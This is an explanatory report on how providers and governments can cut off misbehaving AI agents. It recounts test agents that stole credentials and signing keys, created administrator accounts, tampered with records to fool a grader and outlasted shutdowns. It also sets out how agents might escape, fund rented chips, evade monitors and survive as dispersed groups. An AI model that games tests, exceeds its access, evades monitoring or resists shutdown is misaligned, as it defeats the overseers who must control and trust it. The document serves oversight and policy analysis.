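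## Cutting off keys, accounts and running agents

A provider that finds an agent misusing its service has options ranging from blocking a single request to withdrawing a whole model. A narrow measure may leave the agent with other ways to continue, but broader measures also cut off people who have done nothing wrong.

### From one request to a whole model

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed five kinds of measure open to a company that offers its model through an API: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning some uses, and shutting the model down. They wanted companies to prepare these measures, and write them into customers' contracts, before an emergency. Otherwise, a company might hesitate for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers to a less careful competitor.

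The 2023 range of measures was intended mainly for released models with outside customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a customer, so OpenAI had to stop a whole class of its own running jobs. The table adds that measure to a simplified version of the 2023 range.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who may suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or block a request | One harmful step, or the pace of many | The agent, which can try something else | A programmer or security tester whose request looks suspicious |
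| Revoke a key | Every program that uses the key, including all copies of the agent | Other keys on the account, and ordinary programs the agent has already started | The key's owner, whose own software stops too |
| Suspend an account | All of one customer's keys and sessions | Accounts the agent holds under other names or with other companies | A whole business and the people it serves |
| Stop a class of running jobs | Every job of one kind, including agents nobody has caught yet | Other kinds of job, and any accounts the agents created | Researchers or customers with innocent jobs of the same kind |
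| Withdraw a model | Every agent that uses the provider's copies of the model | Agents on other models, and copies the provider doesn't control | Everyone who relies on the model |

Slowing an agent down gives the owners of its targets much longer to notice it. The agent that Symantec's decoy captured had a limit of 100,000 steps. At one step every five seconds, it would reach that limit in about six days. At one step a minute, it would need about ten weeks. But slowing requests on one key achieves little if the agent has a dozen others.

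A provider should be more certain before it takes a broader measure. In the earlier example, holding the 10,000 requests flagged by the first filter for a few seconds would bother hardly anyone, but suspending 10,000 accounts would be a disaster. Flags that remain after the second check are more likely to be correct, which might justify pausing those sessions until a person reviews them, but probably not closing the accounts.

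Stopping an agent can do damage even when it is justified. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database, revoking its key may leave the records split between the old database and the new one.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested keeping a list of customers who retain access when others lose it, to limit the harm from broad restrictions. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company lowers the hourly request limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In another, the company withdraws its model completely because attackers could break into the exempt accounts and continue from there. The second case looks more realistic now than it did in 2023, because agents in the Hugging Face attack collected dozens of working credentials, and an exempt account would be an obvious one to steal.

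Withdrawing a model has also become harder. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once other businesses had built products on them, as many now have.

### An agent that depends on three providers

Suppose an agent runs on a hosted model with an API key stolen from the web shop. It has also gained access to the shop's cloud account, where its loop software runs on a rented server, and it has a token for the site that stores the shop's code.

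The model's provider notices first and revokes the key. The agent can't act any further, because its software now gets an error message instead of a reply. But the server keeps running, and so does any ordinary program the agent started there, such as a scanner or a cryptocurrency miner, which needs no language model. The shop's cloud bill keeps growing. If the agent's software has a spare key, the agent can resume its work.

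If the cloud company shuts down the server first, the key and the token still work from any other machine. If the code site acts first, the agent loses the shop's code but keeps its model and its server. None of the three companies can cut off all of the agent's access alone, and the first to act may alert whoever is behind the agent.

The model's provider is usually best placed to alert the other companies involved, since the agent's requests tend to show which services it is using. The provider should save a record of those requests before it cuts the agent off. If the shop has asked for zero data retention, the provider may have no record to save, and the cloud company may learn of the problem only when the shop complains about its bill.

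Revoking the stolen credentials may not be enough either, because an agent can use one credential to create another. Say the agent steals the code site's token, uses it to create a second token, and uses the second to add a new administrator. If the site then revokes only the stolen token, the second token and the administrator account still work, because the site's software treats them as created by a legitimate user.

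The site therefore has to trace everything created with the stolen token after nine o'clock, then everything created with those credentials, and revoke it all at once. If it revokes them slowly, a credential that is still active can create more. The shop's staff may have made some of the new credentials, but they can easily replace them.

A stolen signing key is harder to deal with. A service uses its signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so a thief who has the key can make valid tokens. The service has no list of these tokens, so it can't revoke them individually. It has to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate user's tokens.

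OpenAI reports that on 26 June, agents obtained an administrator token on its package server and used it within about half an hour to create two administrator accounts. Revoking the token alone would have left both accounts in place. In July, the agents took the server's signing key, which let a different model's agents regain control six days later, even though they had no program of their own on the server.

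Investigators can rarely be sure they have found every credential an intruder touched. Hugging Face revoked the ones it knew about, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing keys is tedious and sometimes breaks working software, but it does less harm than leaving an intruder with a valid key.

### OpenAI's containment, 20 to 29 July

OpenAI's responders began to stop ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board. They also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. The worked example covers a smaller task from that afternoon, tracing two credentials.

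The same day, OpenAI blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym. It first cut all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes, and later removed the package server from them. These measures also stopped a great deal of harmless research, but OpenAI didn't yet know how far the agents had got, and the disruption mostly affected its own staff.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every job on the family of internal research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights. On 25 July, it ended all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the main model in the attack and the models derived from it. Someone then found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family. It had little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July.

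OpenAI doesn't say that this checkpoint did anything wrong. But it was still available six days after staff had reported the family's jobs as shut down, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of its own models. A research company may save many checkpoints of one model and give them to different teams. Staff who are told to withdraw the model can remove only the copies that somebody has recorded, and they are most likely to overlook copies that are rarely used.

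OpenAI isolated the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began encrypting them with new keys. Keeping the weights lets investigators run further tests, but it also leaves a capable model that someone could steal. O'Brien and colleagues had included destroying a model as the most extreme response in their range.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but OpenAI left it available to customers. That seems defensible, since the customers' version runs with the filters and instructions that OpenAI had switched off for the test. Withdrawing the model would have harmed a great many people to prevent another attack that these safeguards already made much less likely.

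Even so, the internal shutdown disrupted OpenAI's training. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said on 26 August that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### Who may stop a run, and how fast

Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the attack, staff who can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes should pause the activity. In June, staff had let a suspicious run continue because they were unsure about it. Severe alerts include any breach of a critical security boundary, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves.

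OpenAI is also writing down which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is specifying who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. A rule on who may approve restarts would have mattered on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed testing too early.

OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for notifying staff, so an agent may have an hour to act after the monitor flags it. An hour is too long to prevent a first theft, though cutting the agent off then should limit what it does afterwards. On 9 July, agents found the exposed credentials for an outside storage account and were using them 45 minutes later.

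OpenAI is building tools to find and halt every test of a given type, or every test that uses a given kind of agent. It also plans an automatic stop for when nobody answers an alert, and eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Automatic shutdown suits internal tests better than customers' work. If a test stops by mistake, the researcher loses some time and money but can run it again. A business whose agent answers patients' calls or pays suppliers may not recover so easily, and it has no say over the threshold for shutdown. A provider could pause such an agent's riskier actions automatically and leave any further steps to a person.

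### Keys that strangers can find

Providers can avoid many of these decisions if stolen keys stop working early. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub scan public uploads for text that matches the known formats of API keys. When they find a match, they tell the company that issued the key, which can revoke it automatically or warn the owner. Revoking a key may break the owner's software without notice, so some companies only send a warning. Revoking first seems better for a key that can spend money or change data, because the owner has to replace it anyway.

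Exposed keys can remain usable for a long time. On 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face token that was already public, and on 26 May agents found six exposed tokens. In July, an agent found 14 tokens. Hugging Face had issued them and was hosting the dataset file they were in, so it could have looked for them without a report from another company. A simple scanner might still have missed them. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, which suggests that they weren't in their usual form, and a scanner that checks only code would not have opened a dataset.

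These cases show that companies may have little time to revoke an exposed key. A company that checked for exposed keys once a day could easily have been too late to protect the storage account. The cases don't show how often companies revoke keys in time, because when a company revokes a key promptly, there is no break-in to report.

Short-lived credentials avoid some of this race. A program proves its identity and receives a token that works for, say, an hour, then asks for a new one. A token found in an old file will almost certainly have expired. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials after the Hugging Face attack, along with "least privilege", which means giving each credential only the permissions its job requires.

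Short-lived credentials help much less if the intruder controls a machine that can request new ones. In July, the agents placed a program on Hugging Face's worker machines that sent back each machine's temporary credentials when it started. The expiry time hardly mattered while the agents could collect fresh credentials. By contrast, OpenAI's rebuilt package server issued agents access tokens valid for a year, four days after staff had revoked the agents' credentials. The agents later tried to gain administrator access with them but failed.

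A spending limit works even if nobody knows a key has leaked. The theft of the Mexican developers' Gemini key cost them about $1,700 an hour. A limit of $500 a month would have stopped the thief in under 20 minutes if the charges registered promptly. It would also have cut off the developers' own product until they noticed.

A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key but doesn't prevent misuse. An agent that uses a stranger's key without permission to finish one repair may spend only a few dollars, and an attacker with a thousand keys can take a little from each. Limits also poorly suit customers like METR, whose normal use is large and irregular. They would do better with a separate key and limit for each project, so that one stolen key can't use up their whole budget.

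### Warning other companies

According to Willison, OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Such a match is strong evidence that both companies are investigating the same attack, because two investigators are unlikely to find the same long random string by chance. A match on the 14 user tokens would have been much weaker evidence, because any thief could have found them in public.

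This suggests that companies should tell each other early on which credentials an intruder used, from which machines and accounts, and when. If they report only that an advanced agent broke in, other companies have nothing to search for. They can compare credentials without sending them by calculating a fingerprint of each one, a short code that can't practically be turned back into the original credential.

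Those affected in July shared a fair amount of information, though mostly after the damage was done. OpenAI notified the services where its agents had used people's accounts, and admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security professionals. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity. That advice inconvenienced many people, but three days after the lockout Hugging Face was still working out who had been affected.

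Public reports often leave out details that other victims need. OpenAI still calls the storage service "Organization 1", so a company reading the report can't search its own records for traffic to that service. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the name, since the service was not at fault and OpenAI says it found no wider effect there. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the summer's disclosures varied in detail, with AISI's the most thorough, and asked what a standard form should contain. A list of times, accounts and credential fingerprints would be a sensible start.

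### What European law requires and allows

Companies can no longer decide entirely for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The Commission says these developers had to comply from August 2025, but that it could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. The July break-in therefore happened when the rules applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

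The European Commission can now demand documents (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page says that the Commission may "request" providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the technology lawyer Barry Scannell, quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), says that the AI Office can't restrict models and that its strongest power is to fine. Scannell is right in the sense that the Commission can't restrict a model itself and has to ask the provider, backed by the threat of a fine.

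This makes the law poorly suited to emergency shutdowns. OpenAI stopped its main model within days of the alert, but the Commission was still reading the companies' answers more than four months later. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people in July. The law is better suited to making companies build their own ways to stop their models, and to checking afterwards whether they used them.

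By early September, the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. On 9 October, its panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting that covered loss-of-control incidents. A few days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

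Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

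### The dispute over research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were all taking part in tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

One reply is that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's production systems is in the real world. But that exclusion could cover only tests that a company deliberately runs in the real world, and nobody had planned a test there. Another reply came from Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

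The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it will judge each incident separately. Apollo Research argues that the Act applies once a developer deploys a system internally. This argument is stronger for a model that staff use every day to write code than for one still in testing, which the company may not have deployed at all.

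Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg about another possible route. The incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would shift attention from what the agents did to whether the company took reasonable precautions, and a failure to take them is also easier to prove.

The exemption for research before release may apply differently to the two models in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so it is hard to describe a test of it as research before release. The internal research model drove most of the attack, but OpenAI never meant to sell it, so the argument for exempting it is stronger. As now worded, the law could cover the model that did less of the damage and exempt the other, which would be odd.

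Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation quickly. He says that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption turns out to cover agents that escape from tests.

### California's narrower duty to report

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As signed, it requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not give the state the power to recall a model.

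The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that steals credentials and private code doesn't qualify on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records to fool a grader, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception, so this provision might apply. But a prosecutor would still have to show the greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard because the attack's main aim was a better test score.

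## Whether an agent could survive being cut off

If an agent ran an open-weight or stolen model on outside machines, the model's developer would have no access to revoke. Sourbut classed such an escape as hypothetical, so the debate relies on estimates and on evidence about the separate parts of an escape.

In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes how an escape might begin. An agent that bends rules to reach its goal finds a way to run on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying for the service or by running unnoticed on someone else's account. The cloud company could still shut the agent down if it found the right machine, so Aguirre overstates the problem when he says that at that point "there's no one to turn you off". But an agent with copies elsewhere could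 lose one and keep running.

### The rogue replication argument

METR set out a detailed version of this worry in November 2024 and called it "rogue replication". It has five premises:

1. A capable model gets onto compute that its developer does not control.
2. The agents running on it gain enough income to cover their costs.
3. They obtain more compute, although they have no legal identity.
4. They stay dispersed enough that nobody can shut them all down.
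5. They grow large enough to matter.

Getting an open-weight model onto outside compute is already easy, and agents have done it themselves in tests on poorly defended machines. The weights of the best hosted models are harder to take. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, while Meta and xAI had none that outsiders knew of. An agent that escapes is therefore most likely to run on an open-weight model, which would probably be weaker than the best hosted ones.

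### What the chips would cost

If a chip that can run large models rents for $2 an hour, renting one for a year costs about $17,500, and renting 10,000 costs about $175 million.

| Chips | What they could run | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One copy of the largest Qwen model in Palisade's replication tests | $96 | $35,000 |
| 8 | One typical AI server | $384 | $140,000 |
| 160 | One copy of a model with ten trillion parameters | $7,680 | $2.8 million |
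| 10,000 | About 60 copies of that larger model | $480,000 | $175 million |

These figures assume chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the 160-chip estimate is rough. One copy of a model can run many agents at once, so 60 copies could run thousands.

Agents have so far been poor at earning this kind of money honestly. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. At $2 a chip-hour, the $5,000 would have rented one eight-chip server for 13 days. In another experiment, by the company Andon Labs, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

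An agent might make more money from crime, which tests of honest business don't measure. But whoever stole METR's API key used a little under $30,000 of credits a day, so an agent would need about 17 thefts of that size at once to reach $480,000 a day. It would also have to turn the stolen credits into money before it could rent chips. It could avoid this step by stealing time on the chips themselves, but it would then depend on the victims not noticing their bills.

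A group of 10,000 chips would leave physical traces too. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about a kilowatt, the group would use 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Splitting the chips among many sites would make each site less conspicuous but would also mean more landlords, invoices and deliveries. An agent probably couldn't reach this size without some bank, cloud company or electricity supplier having a record of it.

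A cloud company has many small customers who spend $96 a day, the price of two chips, and little reason to look closely at any of them. So a small group could plausibly go unnoticed for a long time, but it would be running a small model, which usually has weaker judgement. Even a single copy of the ten-trillion-parameter model would cost as much as the payroll of a small firm.

### Whether chips are scarce enough to stop it

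In an online debate in 2024, Hjalmar Wijk of METR disputed the claim that an agent with no legal identity would struggle to get advanced chips because supply is limited and lawful companies want all they can get. He pointed out that large numbers of suitable chips were already spread around the world untracked, and that sellers asked buyers for very little identification. Another participant had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check. At the assumed price, those 24 chips would cost about $1,150 a day.

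Wijk thought keeping such agents from getting any chips would take an enormous effort. Even if the United States and its allies bought or confiscated the chips already in private hands, some other country might keep laxer rules to attract business.

He did not expect rogue agents to obtain even 5% of the world's chips, or to compete with a well-funded lawful company. He thought governments could keep them away from most of the supply, and that this would get easier as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. But he argued that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted worldwide effort. Chip scarcity is a good reason to doubt that an agent could grow to 10,000 chips, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could survive on 20.

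### How long before a serious mistake

An agent in hiding has to keep avoiding mistakes. 80,000 Hours lists cloud logs, bills and network monitoring among the records that could expose one inside a company. If anybody investigates, these records all have to be consistent with each other for the agent to stay hidden. An agent on outside hardware has fewer people watching it, but it has to deal with strangers who can report it.

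Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that gets it shut down. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting a month, a 40% chance of lasting three months, and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. This accumulating risk is the best reason to doubt that a single agent would survive for long, and 1% a day seems low given how the shop in San Francisco went.

Wijk replied that the agents need not be in one place. If they work as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, one group's mistake doesn't shut down the others, and he noted that police and armies have found hacker networks and insurgencies very hard to eliminate. The arithmetic partly supports him. If 100 independent groups each have a 1% daily risk of being shut down, there is about a 92% chance that at least one survives the year.

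But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so investigators who learn to recognise one group can probably recognise most of the others. Human insurgents differ from each other much more. Some of those most worried about replication reply that shutdowns would select for the agents best at avoiding them. That would require the agents to differ from each other. They could easily vary their notes and instructions, but retraining the model takes far more compute than running it, and hunted agents are short of compute.

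Whether the agents spread or die out also depends on how fast they grow compared with how fast people find them. If they could double their chips every month, companies and police would have to shut down more than half of the chips each month to shrink the group. At 20% growth a month, shutting down a sixth each month would stop the growth. An agent that started with one eight-chip server would need a little over ten doublings to reach 10,000 chips, so even if it doubled every month, companies and police would have most of a year to act before it reached that size. The job would also get easier as the group grew, since larger groups leave more traces.

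### Whether an escaped agent would matter

Wijk's critics in 2024 mostly conceded that an agent might survive but denied that its survival would matter much. They argued that an escaped agent would work at the edges of society, with little compute, while constantly dealing with attempts to shut it down. To stay dangerous, it would have to improve as fast as AI companies improved their own models, and those companies would have vastly more chips. The critics worried more about the millions of agents that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive jobs, since some of those agents might be misaligned too.

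This seems right as long as AI development continues at full speed. If governments slowed it down because the risks had become too great, escaped agents could keep improving and might overtake the companies that had stopped. The critics answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue agents. One person who shared the worry accepted part of this, but guessed that escaped powerful AI might still make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Even as a guess, this is a clearer reason for concern than the idea of an agent outgrowing every AI company.

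An agent could also do harm without getting big. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a botnet, a network of machines under malicious control, could cause billions of dollars in damage. He thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet in only six to 12 months. Other experts find this far-fetched. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne blame carelessness for the summer's events. But an agent could do just as much damage whether it got out through carelessness or its own skill.

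METR gave rogue replication lower priority after setting out the argument, although its staff disagreed about how much weight the threat deserved. The main case for lower priority is that a misaligned agent inside an AI company could do anything an escaped agent could do with a few hundred chips, and would have many more chips to do it with. Some critics added that researchers had first used replication as a convenient benchmark for dangerous abilities that are harder to measure, and that people had later mistaken it for a threat in its own right.

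METR does not seem to have reversed that ranking since the 2026 incidents, but it has become more worried about a related danger, in which agents never leave the company.

### A foothold inside an AI company

An agent already inside an AI company doesn't need income or a false identity, because the chips are there and the company pays for them. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could exploit this. The report uses "rogue deployment" to mean a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which differs slightly from Redwood Research's definition.

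METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a significant one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours reports that the weaknesses at Anthropic would have given an agent only enough compute to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

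Part of the evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found. But METR points out that he could plan in private. If the monitors had been able to read his notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. The most capable models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a model planning the same thing would normally leave notes that monitors could read. This protection will weaken if models' reasoning keeps becoming less informative, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

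The models were also bad at judging how to stay hidden. Rein prepared 16 effective strategies for getting around the monitoring and 16 ineffective ones, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. When agents attempted sabotage in METR's tests, they gave incoherent justifications and drew attention to themselves while checking their own work. Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything.

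The July incident only partly fits this picture. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its package server for much longer than Rein's estimate for Anthropic, though they survived more because staff weren't paying attention than because they hid well. About four days after OpenAI made stopping them a priority, it reported that it had shut down every job on the models concerned. That agrees with METR's conclusion about high-priority efforts, but the case was easy because OpenAI had launched the runs itself and knew where most of them were.

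Before the Hugging Face attack, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". In August, one of the attack's outside investigators gave her personal view that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting deployment inside an AI company. She feared that they could then weaken the company's monitoring and get newer models to join them while the company kept supplying the chips.

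Her forecast is more persuasive about ability than about motive. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and would have needed some other reason to keep going once it ended. An agent short of compute for a hard task might start a small deployment, but the task would give it little reason to keep that deployment running for months.

### Checking customers and tracing chips

Banks and some other financial firms must verify their customers' identities, a duty often called "know your customer". Cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents advanced chips, which would make it harder for an escaped agent to find hardware.

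In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The rule was still a proposal in 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked the executive order on AI that had called for part of it. American cloud companies have therefore been largely free to decide how closely to check their customers. The proposal also only partly addressed this problem, because it was aimed at foreign hackers and foreign AI developers, and an agent could just as well use an American customer's account.

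Checks on cloud customers would work best against an agent that is trying to expand. If they applied only to customers renting 100 chips or more, they would exempt most small businesses and still cover an agent running one copy of a very large model, but they would miss an agent using two chips. Lowering the threshold to two would mean checking students and hobbyists, which would somewhat reduce their privacy, and cloud companies would complain that customers would move to competitors abroad.

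Identity checks also fail when an agent takes over the account of a customer who has already passed them, so the cloud company still has to watch for sudden changes in use. It would help to repeat the check when a customer asks for many more chips, and to contact the customer by some route other than the account.

Some strategists would go further and treat advanced chips rather like the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments would track shipments and inventories, and chips would report their location. The main purpose is to stop smuggling, but an inventory would also help investigators find which data centre a rogue agent was using. Such a system would cover new chips much better than those already sold, and it would miss chips in countries that declined to take part. It would also show governments in detail where private computing power is located, which many owners would resist.

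Payments are easier to follow than chips in one respect, because financial companies already look for suspicious transfers. These companies would have a fair chance of noticing $480,000 a day going from unexplained sources to chip owners, but hardly any chance of noticing $96 a day. Like the customer checks, payment monitoring limits how large an agent's operation can become but does little to stop the smallest ones.

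American lawmakers have also proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models, under an "AI Kill Switch Act" that Reuters (2026) reported on 23 July. A separate bill from six House members of both parties would require independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. An order to halt a model could work well on a developer or cloud company that is running it, but the authorities would have no one to send the order to if a copy were on a machine nobody had identified. The audits might do more to prevent escape, since better security makes it harder for an agent to take the weights.

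### Measures of last resort

If all this fails, and an AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, the United States could in theory act alone and at short notice. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, examines three ways to do so and considers only the most extreme cases.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside about tenfold, and large computing centres may be better protected than most buildings. The pulse could therefore leave the AI's chips working while wrecking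 the power grids that people would need to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. Vermeer finds formidable technical obstacles to a shutdown, because the internet has many redundant routes and no single owner. A shutdown would also cut off services that societies depend on, including the communications needed to coordinate a response. A copy stored on a disk would still be there when the connection came back.

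His remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt or hinder the rogue system. These would do far less collateral damage if they worked, but nobody knows whether they would. They might also get out of control themselves, so improvising this plan during an emergency seems risky.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. This seems right, at least about the nuclear option, which would be absurd against an agent on 160 rented chips and might well fail against an AI capable enough to justify it.

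Officials would also need to identify who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, because the international response depended on it. Identifying the attacker took nine days after the July break-in, and a government that suspected a foreign power might have less time than that to decide whether to retaliate.

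Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, because they don't reach the whole world. He expects them to be critical to any real strategy. They also suit today's agents much better than the three global options do, and money spent on finding an agent's servers would probably achieve more than any of those options.
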